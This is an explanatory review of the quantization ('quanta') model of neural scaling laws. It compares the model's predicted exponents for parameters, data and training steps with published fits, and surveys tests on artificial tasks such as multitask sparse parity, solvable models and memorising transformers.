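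The apparent exponent can also exceed α if the number of quanta is finite. Suppose α is 0.083 but only a million quanta exist. After a model has learned a thousand of them, the apparent exponent is 0.19, more than twice α, because quanta beyond the millionth would have contributed much of the remaining loss. With α = 1, the same cut-off would barely change the exponent at that point.

Michaud and colleagues do not explain why use frequencies should follow a power law. Gokhale tries to avoid this assumption by treating training as a series of hops over barriers between better and worse internal algorithms, with exponentially distributed barrier heights. This gives a power law in training time, but he also assumes that the error is inversely proportional to the number of barriers crossed. In terms of quanta, this second assumption is already a power law in n with α = 1.

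### What the model adds to Hutter's

Michaud and colleagues describe Hutter's model as arguably the closest earlier work to theirs. In both models, the learner learns each item completely or not at all, the items' frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, and the excess loss is proportional to the total probability of the items not yet learned.

The main addition in the quantization model is the number n of quanta learned, which links resources to loss. Hutter's formula gives the error directly from the amount of data. In the quantization model, the loss depends only on n, and separate assumptions determine how many quanta a given network, dataset or training run allows. Those assumptions could be wrong even if the relation between n and loss is right, or the reverse. A single α gives different exponents for different resources because n does not grow at the same rate with every resource. With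 α = 1, learning ten times as many items cuts the excess loss about tenfold in either model, but Hutter's learner needs a hundred times as much data to learn them.

Cagnetta and colleagues' objection that memorising cannot explain generalisation is weaker against the quanta model, because a quantum by definition works on new inputs. But the model assumes this without explaining how a network learns a general skill from particular examples. The model also makes α harder to measure. Researchers can count how often a word occurs in a text, but they must first find the quanta inside a trained network, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* notes that what they find often does not correspond to any interpretable skill.

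In January 2026 Michaud restated the argument in an essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*. As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) summarises it, the essay's derivation is essentially the same as the one from 2023.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* adds a formula in which parameters and data together determine n. In the 2023 model, parameters and data each set a separate limit on the number of quanta. Michaud and colleagues listed this as a weakness, because in practice more of one can make up for less of the other. When n depends on both together, the benefit of a larger network depends on how much distinct text is available.

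*Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a report on language models that combine transformer and recurrent layers, also builds on the quantization model and examines which skills an architecture can express at all. For example, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth cannot track the values of variables through arbitrarily many swaps in a program, while a hybrid can. In the formula for L_n, the loss on a quantum that the network can never learn stays at b however large n becomes. This adds (b − a)·p_k to the loss floor L_inf, so two architectures trained on the same text could have different floors.

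## How parameters, data and training steps limit the number of skills learned

In the quanta model, excess loss falls as n^(−α), so the scaling law for a resource depends on how fast n grows with that resource. Michaud and colleagues work this out for parameters, data and training steps, each time assuming that the other two are plentiful. They offer the results as one possible mechanism, and each result requires an assumption beyond the three hypotheses.

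### One limit at a time

For parameters, the assumption is that every quantum takes up the same number of them, c. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/c quanta, so

n ≈ N/c, L − L_inf ∝ N^(−α), and α_N = α

If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, doubling the size of the network doubles n, the number of quanta it learns. This is a strong assumption, since storing a governor's name presumably takes fewer parameters than storing an algorithm for addition. If the number of parameters varied randomly between quanta, only the constant in the scaling law would change. But if the k-th quantum takes a number of parameters proportional to k^δ, because rarer skills tend to be more complicated, then the first n quanta take a number roughly proportional to n^(1+δ), and the exponent for parameters drops from α to α/(1+δ).

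For data, the assumption is that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. A set of D samples contains about D·p_k examples for quantum k. The last quantum the network can learn is therefore the one for which D·p_n = τ. Putting in the Zipf formula for p_n and solving for n gives

n ≈ (D / (τ·ζ(α+1)))^(1/(1+α)), L − L_inf ∝ D^(−α/(1+α)), and α_D = α/(1+α)

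With α = 1 and τ = 100, a million samples are enough for about 78 quanta and a hundred million for about 780. A hundred times as much data thus reduces the excess loss only tenfold. With α = 0.083, ten times as much data is enough for 8.4 times as many quanta but reduces the excess loss by only 16 percent, because each new quantum is so rarely useful. D counts distinct samples, since going through the same text again doesn't produce new examples of a rare skill.

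The number of steps matters even when data are unlimited, because a network needs time to learn. Each training step adjusts the weights according to the average error on a batch of samples. A quantum that helps on a share p_k of the samples has a correspondingly small influence on that average, so it is plausible that learning it takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p_k. If the first quantum takes T steps, the n-th takes T·n^(1+α), and after S steps the network has learned

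n ≈ (S/T)^(1/(1+α)) quanta, which gives α_S = α/(1+α)

If the first quantum takes 100 steps to learn and α is 1, the hundredth takes a million. Michaud and colleagues make this assumption tentatively, and their only argument for it is that the size of the gradients may follow the same power law as the frequencies.

The scaling exponent is the same whether data or training steps limit the network, and it matches the exponent in Hutter's model.

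### What the threshold changes

Hutter's learner corresponds to τ = 1. A higher threshold raises the excess loss by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent. For example, raising τ tenfold multiplies the excess loss by 3.2 when α is 1 and by 1.19 when α is 0.083.

Michaud and colleagues point out that a threshold well above 1 also makes the curve less noisy. A feature expected to appear once in a training set is missing from 37 percent of such sets, so with τ = 1, luck largely determines which of the rarer features the learner knows. With τ = 100, a quantum with 200 expected examples will almost always reach the threshold, and one with 50 almost never will. The chance of learning a quantum rises from 10 to 90 percent over a 22-fold range of frequencies for τ = 1, but over only a 1.3-fold range for τ = 100. With the higher threshold, networks trained on different samples therefore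 learn nearly the same quanta and have nearly the same loss.

Raising the threshold τ makes the loss vary less between training sets if the number of quanta learned is held fixed. With α = 1 and about a hundred quanta learned, the loss would vary by about 6 percent for τ = 1 and 1.7 percent for τ = 100, but the second learner needs a hundred times as much data to learn that many. If both had the same amount of data, their losses would vary about equally, because the learner with the higher threshold would have learned fewer quanta, and each quantum it might or might not have learned would affect the loss more.

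### Checking the predicted exponents

Since α_N equals α, the model links two exponents that researchers can measure without knowing anything about quanta:

α_D = α_N/(1+α_N)

The data and step exponents should always be smaller than the parameter exponent, though only slightly when the exponents are small. The table compares this prediction with published fits, including the original Chinchilla fit and the re-estimate by Besiroglu and colleagues. The last column gives the α implied by the measured data or step exponent, which should equal α_N.

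| Fit | α_N | Predicted α_D or α_S | Measured | α implied by the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, data | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| Pythia, steps | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 | 0.038 to 0.064 |
| Chinchilla, original fit, data | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 | 0.399 |
| Chinchilla, re-estimate, data | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 | 0.577 |

None of the four rows agrees well with the formula. Kaplan and colleagues found a data exponent about a third higher than predicted, and higher than their parameter exponent, which is impossible under the model. For Pythia, the order is right but the step exponents are too small. The Pythia row is a poor test, however, because Michaud and colleagues took the step exponents from the training curves of only the four smallest models. A small network may be limited by capacity as well as training time, which would flatten its curve.

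The original Chinchilla fit comes closest to the quantization model's prediction, and in 2023 it was mild evidence for the model. Several rival theories predict α_D = α_N, but the measured α_D of 0.285 is nearer to the quantization model's prediction of 0.253 than to the measured α_N of 0.339. The re-estimate favours the rival theories instead, because its data exponent is only 0.018 above its parameter exponent but 0.108 above the quantization model's prediction. The re-estimate deserves more weight because it corrects a fitting error in the original.

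In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues plotted the parameter and data exponents from a range of earlier deep-learning studies, using a literature review compiled by Pablo Villalobos. Most of the points from the study by Rosenfeld and colleagues have a data exponent below the parameter exponent, as the model predicts. But the points scatter widely, and for some studies it was unclear whether the published exponent was for data (α_D) or training steps (α_S). Michaud and colleagues concluded that the results were "too messy to definitively support or contradict our model".

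That verdict still seems fair for the model as a whole, given how much fitted exponents depend on the loss floor. The exact relation between α_D and α_N is harder to defend. The best-known language-model measurements give a data exponent at least as large as the parameter exponent, and no choice of α can produce that.

### Letting the costs vary

One response is to relax the assumptions about capacity and learning time. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes learning as a frontier advancing through a list of patterns ordered by frequency. The patterns correspond to quanta, and the frontier's position is n.

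For data they arrive at the same exponent as before, and they prove that it does not depend on how many examples a pattern requires. For the other two resources they each add a constant. The frontier advances as N^γ, where γ is at most 1 and is lower for architectures that use their parameters inefficiently. The learning time of a pattern is proportional to p_k^(−β). In the notation used so far, the three exponents become

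α_N = γα, α_D = α/(1+α), α_S = α/(β(1+α))

Setting γ and β to 1 recovers the results of Michaud and colleagues. β is included because a common pattern comes up in more training samples, and the network may also learn more from each one. Zou and colleagues find that β is at least 2 in deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network whose training can be analysed mathematically. A pattern that is ten times rarer would then take at least a hundred times as many steps to learn.

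These constants could account for every mismatch in the table. A γ of 0.72 reconciles the two exponents of Kaplan and colleagues, 0.85 those of the original Chinchilla fit and 0.60 those of the re-estimate. With γ = 1, the Pythia step exponents correspond to a β between 1.3 and 2.1. But if γ is chosen separately for each study, the exponents can't be used to test the theory unless someone determines γ independently, for example by counting how many skills networks of different sizes have learned.

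Zou and colleagues tested the framework only on an artificial task designed to satisfy its main assumptions. A small network had to reproduce whichever of 1,000 tokens it received, so learning one token did not help with another. The token frequencies followed Zipf distributions with α between 0.3 and 1.1. The data exponents were 0.24 to 0.55, each slightly above the predicted value and on average within 0.015 of it. The match is good, but it mainly confirms Hutter's formula in a setting close to his own.

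The results for the added constants are less consistent. At α = 0.5, the frontier advanced as the 0.53 power of the network's width, which is proportional to the number of parameters in this design. Every token is equally hard to reproduce, so under the equal-cost assumption the power should be 1. The fixed limit of 10,000 training steps may have contributed to the shortfall. The step exponents imply values of β from 1.65 to 2.49. Zou and colleagues interpret this as support for a constant close to 2, but the lowest value is below their theoretical minimum, and the values tend to rise with α.

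The definition of the frontier requires the zone of half-learned patterns to become negligibly narrow compared with n, but with a fixed threshold that zone keeps the same relative width however much data there is. The exponent is still correct, because it can be derived by summing over all patterns, as Hutter did, but the boundary is only approximately sharp.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

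So far only one resource has been scarce. When several are limited, Zou and colleagues assume that the tightest limit alone determines the excess loss:

L − L_inf ≈ max(A·N^(−α_N), B·D^(−α_D), G·S^(−α_S))

where A, B and G are constants. In terms of skills, the network learns as many quanta as the scarcest resource allows, and a surplus of the others is useless.

This rule gives a recipe for spending a computing budget. Training a language model on D tokens, each seen once, takes computation roughly proportional to N·D. It would be wasteful to buy room for more quanta than the data can teach, or the reverse, so the best split makes the first two terms equal. With γ = 1, that means

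N ∝ compute^(1/(2+α)) and D ∝ compute^((1+α)/(2+α))

For α = 0.083 the two powers are 0.48 and 0.52. This agrees well with the Chinchilla study's main practical finding that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The agreement is not very specific, though, because any theory with nearly equal α_N and α_D gives a nearly even split.

The same reasoning predicts that the loss falls with compute with an exponent of α/(2+α) when the split is optimal. The parameter exponent measured by Kaplan and colleagues gives a predicted compute exponent of 0.037, while they measured 0.050.

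Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a different split, with most additional compute going into larger networks. Zou and colleagues argue that both recommendations are correct under different conditions. In their account, Kaplan's applies when data are so abundant that the trade-off is between network size and the number of training steps. The optimal N then grows as compute to the power α_S/(α_N+α_S).

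That power exceeds one half only if α_S is larger than α_N. With the γ of 0.53 and β of 2.03 that they measured at α = 0.5, α_S is only 0.16 and α_N is 0.27, so the optimal network size grows as the 0.38 power of compute. Most of the extra compute would go into longer training, the reverse of what Kaplan and colleagues advised. The reconciliation works only if γ is well below the value in their experiment or β is well below the theoretical minimum.

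### When parameters and data are both short

The original quanta model and any rule that considers only the tightest limit share a more basic problem. If a network has room for 1,000 quanta but the data contain enough examples for only 500, both predict that the network learns 500 and that doubling its size changes nothing. In practice, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, larger networks learn more from the same data.

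This has become a practical question because developers are running short of new text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* deals with the case in which compute is plentiful but the text is limited, so that a model goes through it many times. The paper replaces the hard limit with a gradual one. If n_N is the number of quanta the parameters allow and n_D the number the data allow, then

1/n = 1/n_N + 1/n_D

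In the example, n is 333 instead of 500. Doubling the network raises it to 400, and further enlargement brings it closer to 500 but never beyond. A network with exactly twice the room it needs for its n quanta requires 2^(1+α) times as much data as an infinitely large one would. Substituting n_N ∝ N and n_D ∝ D^(1/(1+α)) into the formula for the loss gives what the paper calls the quanta scaling law:

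L = L_inf + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)))^α

D is the number of distinct tokens, and A and B are again constants to fit. When either resource is unlimited, the formula reduces to the law for the other. Adding the reciprocals does not follow from the quanta hypotheses. The paper justifies it as a convenient way to join the two limits smoothly.

More data should help a small network less than a large one, because the small network has already used its capacity, and the experiments support this. In the formula that best fits them, going from 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens lowers the loss by about 0.26 nats for a model with 72 million parameters and by about 0.44 nats for one with 1.4 billion. The Chinchilla formula would predict the same reduction for both models, because it has separate terms for parameters and data.

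The researchers trained models of five sizes between those two on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million tokens of web text. For each of the 20 combinations, they searched for the best learning rate, number of passes through the text and weight decay (a penalty on large weights that discourages memorising). The best settings used between 16 and 64 passes. The researchers then fitted several formulas to the 20 losses. As a harder test, they fitted the formulas to the losses from the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens. They also fitted the formulas to separate results from Kim and co-authors. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in nats.

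| Formula | Fitted constants | All 20 combinations | Predictions for 400 million tokens | Results of Kim and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta scaling law | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Muennighoff formula, from 2023, modifies the Chinchilla formula by discounting repeated tokens and surplus parameters. The quanta scaling law has the fewest constants, yet its error on the paper's own runs is roughly half that of the Chinchilla formula. Its exponents for parameters and data both depend on a single α, whereas the Chinchilla exponents are fitted separately. This fit is the most encouraging result so far for the theory, whose predicted link between the exponents had matched older measurements poorly.

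SoftQ, the paper's own proposal, does better still. It adds a constant ρ that controls how abruptly one limit takes over from the other:

L = L_inf + (A·N^(−ρ) + B·D^(−ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

At ρ = 1 this is the quanta scaling law. As ρ grows, it approaches the rule in which only the tightest limit matters. At ρ = α the outer power disappears, leaving a sum of two separate terms as in the Chinchilla formula, but with linked exponents. Fitting ρ therefore measures where real networks fall between independent terms and a hard limit. The fitted ρ is 0.80 for the paper's own runs, where α is 0.14, and 1.45 for the runs of Kim and co-authors, where α is 0.59. Both values are well above α, the additive case. The first gives a softer limit than the quanta scaling law and the second a harder one, so that law's simple sum of reciprocals is at best a compromise.

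The choice of formula also affects practical estimates. The researchers had developed a training method that hides some of the input tokens, and they estimated how much extra text would give the same benefit. At 200 million tokens, the method was equivalent to having 1.47 times as much text under the quanta scaling law, 1.34 times under SoftQ and 1.06 times under the Chinchilla formula.

These fits are good evidence that the effects of parameters and data are not separate, but it is less clear how far they support the idea of quanta. Videau and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different formula, and any theory in which parameters and data both affect one underlying quantity could probably fit the results as well. The fits are also limited to at most 400 million distinct tokens, while the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion.

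The fitted values of α are a more serious difficulty. If α describes how often different skills are needed to predict text, it should be about the same for similar text. Both sets of runs used the same collection of web text, yet the quanta scaling law gives an α of 0.135 for one and 0.50 for the other. The fitted loss floors also differ widely, at 0.23 and 2.32 nats. Here too, the lower floor goes with the smaller exponent. The paper's own grid spans only a factor of 4 in data and 20 in parameters, which is enough to predict nearby losses but too little to determine the exponent and the floor separately.

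## Tests on artificial tasks with known skill frequencies

Fits to language models are a weak test of the quanta model, because nobody knows the true α of text or how many skills a network has learned. In an artificial task, the researcher chooses α and can check every skill separately. Michaud and colleagues designed such a task in 2023, and several later tests use it or a similar one.

### Multitask sparse parity

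The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the string has an even number of ones and 1 otherwise. In a sparse parity problem, only a few bits at fixed positions matter, and the network has to learn which. Multitask sparse parity combines many such problems. Each input starts with control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and the position of that 1 indicates the task. The task bits that follow are random.

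Suppose there are four tasks and six task bits, and task 2 depends on task bits 1, 3 and 6. In the input 0100 101100, the control bits 0100 select task 2. The relevant task bits are 1, 1 and 0, which contain an even number of ones, so the right answer is 0. Flipping task bit 6 would change the answer to 1, but flipping task bit 2 would not affect it. If the control bits were 0010, the answer would depend on the task bits relevant to task 3 instead.

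Parity suits the quanta model because partial knowledge of a task does not lower the loss. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits can still only guess, since the third bit decides the answer. Its loss on that task is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and drops to zero once it can compute the parity. Learning any task therefore lowers the loss on that task by the same amount, and every prediction is monogenic, meaning that it depends on a single quantum. Michaud and colleagues also made the task frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. The design does not determine whether a network learns the tasks in order of frequency, or how many it learns with given resources.

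### The 2023 experiment

Michaud and colleagues used 500 tasks with α = 0.4, where each task is to compute the parity of three of the 100 task bits. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits, and only one is correct for each task. The most common task makes up about 34 percent of the samples and the rarest about 0.006 percent.

The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. To measure the effect of network size and training time, the researchers drew 20,000 fresh samples at each of 200,000 training steps. An average batch contained about 6,900 examples of the most common task and one example of the rarest. To measure the effect of data, they trained a sufficiently wide network repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million samples and recorded its performance when the average test loss was lowest.

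The average loss fell roughly as a power law in all three resources. The loss on each task stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at different times for different tasks. Each task also remained unlearned below a rough network size and a rough amount of data. Networks learned more tasks when they were larger or had more training data, approximately in order of frequency. The curve for network size was noisier than the one for data, possibly because the random starting weights affect which tasks a small network learns.

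*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) measures how much the averaging smooths the curve. In a similar test with independent parity tasks, the drop in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for the median task.

These results show that ordinary training can turn a Zipf distribution of separate skills into a power law for the loss. Michaud and colleagues put the skills and their frequencies into the data, so the results cannot show that language consists of such skills. Text has no control bits to indicate which skill comes next, and its skills may build on each other. Some later versions of the task, such as the one in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), add inputs that combine several parities.

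### Where the exponents miss

The loss curves looked like power laws, but their exponents often differed from the predicted ones. The difference was clearest for training time. For α = 0.4, the quanta model predicts α_S = α/(1+α) ≈ 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. They traced this to rare tasks, which took longer to learn than common ones, but by less than the model assumes. The model takes learning time to be proportional to 1/p_k, whereas the number of steps until a task's loss fell below 0.1 bits grew only as p_k^(−0.81).

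This explains less than half of the gap. With p_k proportional to k^(−1.4), a learning time proportional to p_k^(−0.81) grows as k^1.13, so the exponent becomes 0.4/1.13, or about 0.35.

The limited number of tasks can explain the rest, because it steepens the loss curve. If the list of tasks were infinite, about 7 percent of samples would belong to tasks beyond the 500th. The table shows the resulting average slope for α = 0.4, assuming the network learns each task all at once, in order of frequency.

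| Number of tasks | Learning time | Slope from 1st to 100th task | Slope from 10th to 100th task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | p_k^(−1) | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | p_k^(−0.81) | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 500 | p_k^(−1) | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 500 | p_k^(−0.81) | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The measured 0.45 is within the range of the last row. Ending the list at 500 tasks has a larger effect than the change in learning time. The high step exponent is therefore weak evidence against the quanta model, but any exponent from a short list of tasks is hard to interpret for the same reason.

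The exponent for data scaling was much higher than α/(1+α) when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect that this was due to how they chose when to stop training. The average test loss reached its minimum before the network had learned every task it would eventually learn from the same samples. When they also counted the tasks learned after that point, the number of tasks grew approximately as D^(1/(1+α)), as predicted. This is good evidence for the threshold argument because it directly tests the predicted number of tasks learned.

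The finite length of the task list probably contributes here too, since its effect is largest for small α. With α = 0.2 and 500 tasks, the slope between the 10th and the 100th task would be 0.41 instead of the predicted 0.17, even if the number of learned tasks followed the formula exactly.

The parameter exponent is harder to explain. It should equal α, but the measured value was too low for small α and too high for large α. A short list of tasks would raise the measured exponent at small α, so the true shortfall there must be larger than it looks. The number of learned tasks apparently grew more slowly than the number of parameters. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's size may affect how well training works as well as how much the network can hold.

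The results also depend on the training algorithm. All these networks used Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) repeats the parity experiment with different Adam settings. When Adam averaged the squared gradients over about ten steps instead of the usual thousand, the parameter exponent was consistently lower, but no setting made the predicted relations hold precisely.

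### A model with an exact solution

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) say that later work proved the quanta view for multitask sparse parity, associative memories and two-layer networks. They add that no theory before theirs had predicted the exponents of a modern language model trained on natural text.

The proof for the parity task comes from Nam and colleagues, in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. Their model already contains a ready-made function for each skill, and training only has to turn the functions up. The strength r_k of skill k is the product of two weights, scaled so that 0 means absent and 1 means fully learned. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. With squared error as the loss, the strength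 after S steps is

r_k(S) = 1 / (1 + (1/r_0 − 1)·e^(−c·p_k·S))

where r_0 is the small initial strength and c depends on the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve. If r_0 is one thousandth, the skill reaches 5 percent of its full strength after 4.0/(c·p_k) steps and 95 percent after 9.9/(c·p_k). If r_0 is one millionth, these figures rise to 10.9 and 16.8. A smaller start lengthens the plateau but not the rise, so the change looks more abrupt.

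The formula depends on S only through the product p_k·S, so a skill that is ten times rarer follows the same curve stretched tenfold in time. Learning time is therefore proportional to 1/p_k, which Michaud and colleagues had to assume but which here follows from gradient descent. Nam and colleagues use this result to prove the quanta model's exponents for steps, data, parameters and compute, along with the constant factors and bounds on the error.

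They also give an intuitive derivation in which the model finishes learning each skill before it starts the next. This is realistic only for the first few skills, because the gaps between later ones are too short. With α = 0.6, the first skill can go from 5 to 95 percent before the second reaches 5 percent if r_0 is below about 0.3 percent. For the hundredth skill to finish before the next begins, r_0 would have to be below about 10^(−160). The power law still holds when the skills overlap because all their learning curves have the same shape.

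In the solvable model, having a finite number of skills can make the loss fall faster than the predicted power law. This happened in a simulation with 50,000 skills and α = 0.1, where a formula that accounted for the finite number matched the loss better.

### Predicting when each task appears

Real networks do not start with ready-made skill functions, so they learn more slowly than the solvable model. Nam and colleagues corrected for this by training a two-layer network on a single parity task and fitting one constant for each resource. Learning took 22 times as long as in the uncorrected model, and the network needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons. The number of examples is a measurement of the threshold τ in the quanta model.

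They then used these constants to predict when a network would learn each of five tasks with α = 0.6. The most common task makes up 59 percent of the samples and the rarest 4.5 percent. The network should therefore learn the most common task from about 1,350 samples and the rarest from about 17,700. The rarest should also take 13 times as many steps, and a network should need 20 hidden neurons to learn all five.

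The predictions captured when the tasks appeared for all three resources, although the details differed. In training time, the network started to learn each task at about the predicted moment but took longer to finish, because several neurons contribute to one parity and some of them learn slowly. With more data, performance on each task improved more abruptly than predicted. The results for size varied a lot between runs, because a network sometimes used neurons for a rarer task instead of a more common one. This supports the suspicion that starting weights caused the noise in the 2023 experiment.

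This is a stronger test than fitting a power law to the average loss, because Nam and colleagues fixed the constants before looking at the other tasks. But it covers only five tasks, whose frequencies differ by at most a factor of 13, so it provides little evidence about a long tail. A transformer trained on five tasks with α = 0.9 also started to learn each task at a time proportional to 1/p_k.

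### Gradient descent on pairs of words

The solvable model and the parity task both assume separate skills. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a simpler learner on data closer to text. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current token alone. The paper's model is linear and minimises squared error, so learning what follows one token doesn't change its predictions for what follows another. Each token therefore acts as a separate skill.

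They assume that the frequencies of the tokens follow a Zipf distribution, and that the frequencies of the possible next tokens do too. After S steps of gradient descent with step size η, the excess loss is then proportional to

Σ p_k·(1 − η·p_k)^(2S)

where p_k is the frequency of the k-th token. This is almost the same as Hutter's formula, with 2S in place of the number of samples, although the bigram model learns each token gradually. For α above 0 it gives the same exponent, α/(1+α).

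Single words have an α close to 0, where the loss no longer follows a power law. For a vocabulary of size d, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows as d^(1−ε) to reduce the excess loss to a fraction ε of its initial value. With 32,000 tokens and ignoring constant factors, that is about 180 steps to halve the excess loss and about 11,000 to cut it to a tenth. The excess loss falls in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps. If long-tailed data explain the power laws of language models, the relevant skills probably have a slightly lighter tail than words do.

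Kunstner and Bach also analyse sign descent, a common stand-in for Adam that changes every weight by the same amount, however small its gradient. Rare tokens have small gradients, so they benefit most. At α = 0, the number of steps grows only as the square root of d, which makes sign descent about a hundred times faster than gradient descent for common vocabulary sizes. The formulas for both methods came close to the measured curves for a bigram model with 32,000 tokens of real web text.

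The optimiser may explain why rare parity tasks took less time to learn than expected in the 2023 experiment by Michaud and colleagues. They trained with Adam and found that learning time scaled as p_k^(−0.81), while Nam and colleagues trained two-layer networks with plain gradient descent and found that 1/p_k worked well. But the two experiments also differed in their loss function, number of tasks and definition of when a network has learned a task.

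### How many items fit

The quanta model assumes that the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) calculates the capacity of a memory that resembles some inner layers of a transformer. The memory represents each input and output by a random vector of d numbers and stores all input-output pairs as a sum in one d-by-d matrix. To recall an output, it multiplies the matrix by the input's vector and picks the output whose vector best matches the result.

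Such a memory makes mistakes when it has never seen the input, or when other stored pairs drown out the right one. With the best method of storage and Zipf frequencies, the error is proportional to

d^(−α) + D^(−α/(1+α))

The second term is Hutter's law. The first term corresponds to the quantization model's law for parameters if capacity is measured by d, because the memory holds roughly the d most common pairs. But if each of the matrix's d² entries counts as a parameter, then N = d², so the number of stored pairs grows only as the square root of N and the exponent for parameters is α/2.

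The best method stores only about as many pairs as fit, all with equal weight. If the memory instead weights each pair by its frequency, the common pairs take up far more capacity than they need, and the exponent for d falls from α to α/(2(1+α)). With α = 1, halving the error takes 16 times the width instead of 2 times. If the memory gives equal weight to far more pairs than fit, it recalls hardly anything reliably.

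Gradient descent does not automatically find the best method. Cabannes and colleagues show that large steps store rare pairs but can overwrite earlier ones, while small steps leave rare pairs too weak to recall. How well a model learns the most useful items first, up to capacity, therefore depends on the training method.

Transformers seem to use their capacity more efficiently than the random memory does. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers of different sizes on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, with Zipf frequencies and α = 0. Random sequences have no structure to generalise from, so the networks could only memorise them. The networks memorised the sequences approximately in order of frequency, and the number memorised was proportional to the number of parameters, at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter.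 The quanta model assumes this behaviour for items of equal size.

Real skills may differ in size. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) trained networks with widths from 8 to 128 on artificial tasks with power-law frequencies. The tasks learned at each width closely matched the predicted thresholds for four frequency distributions. But when the frequencies fell steeply, wider networks used part of their extra width to represent common tasks in more detail rather than to learn rarer ones. Learning a second piece of a common task can help more than learning the first piece of a rare one, so the number of learned tasks did not keep pace with width.

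### How long a rare skill takes

Parity tasks and stored pairs are designed to keep the skills separate. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) prove that a network can also learn skills separately when its parts could interfere with each other. A two-layer teacher network labels random inputs, and a two-layer student network learns to reproduce the labels. Each teacher neuron acts as a quantum. All of these neurons affect every label, so they differ in how strongly they contribute rather than in how often.

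Ren and colleagues show that a student neuron with small enough initial weights barely changes for a long time and then quickly aligns with one teacher neuron, even though it could be drawn towards several at once. The matched teacher neuron then no longer contributes to the error, so the other student neurons can align with the rest. The proof requires that the teacher neurons respond to perpendicular directions in the input, that they are few compared with the number of inputs, and that the learning rate is very small.

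If the k-th teacher neuron accounts for a share of the loss proportional to k^(−(1+α)), the exponent for the student's width is α, as in the quanta model. The exponent for training steps is 2α/(1+α), twice the quanta model's value, because the loss depends on the square of a neuron's strength, while its learning time is inversely proportional to the strength itself. A neuron that accounts for a hundredth as much of the loss takes ten times as long to learn.

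That exponent describes the loss during a single run with a fixed learning rate. Ren and colleagues also consider separate runs of different lengths, each with a learning rate suited to its length. Longer runs are meant to recover weaker neurons, which requires smaller learning rates. Across these runs, the exponent for the number of samples is again α/(1+α). A scaling law fitted to one training curve can therefore have twice the exponent of one fitted to separate runs.

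In a simulation with 1,024 teacher neurons and α = 0.6, the best loss for each amount of compute followed a slope of roughly 1/3, as the theory predicts. The slope was slightly steeper than predicted because the list of neurons was finite, as in the parity experiment.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even weaker effect of rarity. The quanta model requires the same number of examples, τ, for each skill, but their transformers needed fewer presentations to memorise rarer sequences. The number fell with rank k as k^(−0.7) in 12-layer transformers and as k^(−0.85) in one-layer transformers. This trend held up to a certain rank, which was higher for larger networks. If it extends to the thousandth sequence, which is a thousand times rarer than the first, the 12-layer transformers would take only about eight times as long to memorise that sequence as the first.

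The table compares these results and includes the deep linear networks that Zou and colleagues analysed. In it, p_k is the frequency or, for the student network, the share of the loss.

| Setting | Growth of learning time |
|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, Zou and colleagues | p_k^(−2) or steeper |
| Solvable parity model, Nam and colleagues | p_k^(−1) |
| Bigram model with gradient descent, Kunstner and Bach | p_k^(−1) |
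| Parity networks with Adam, Michaud and colleagues | p_k^(−0.81) |
| Student network at a fixed learning rate, Ren and colleagues | p_k^(−0.5) |
| Memorising transformers with 12 layers, Nguyen and colleagues | p_k^(−0.3) |
| Memorising transformers with one layer, Nguyen and colleagues | p_k^(−0.15) |

The step exponent α_S is α/(1+α) divided by the size of the power in the table. For α = 0.4, a power of 2 gives 0.14 and a power of 0.3 would give 0.95. The skill frequencies therefore do not determine α_S on their own. Of the quanta model's predictions, the one for training steps depends most on the network and the optimiser.

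Rarer sequences needed fewer presentations because the transformers had become better at memorising by the time they learned them. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones halfway through training, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. The largest one-layer network memorised some of the new sequences after seeing them once. Part of the reason is that the attention layers, which gather information from earlier positions, had learned a general way to tell sequences apart, while later layers stored the sequences themselves. Learning one sequence made the next easier to learn even though the two were unrelated, and larger networks memorised more sequences and did so faster. In the quanta model, items do not affect each other, and extra parameters only let the network store more of them.

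## Whether language models learn in steps

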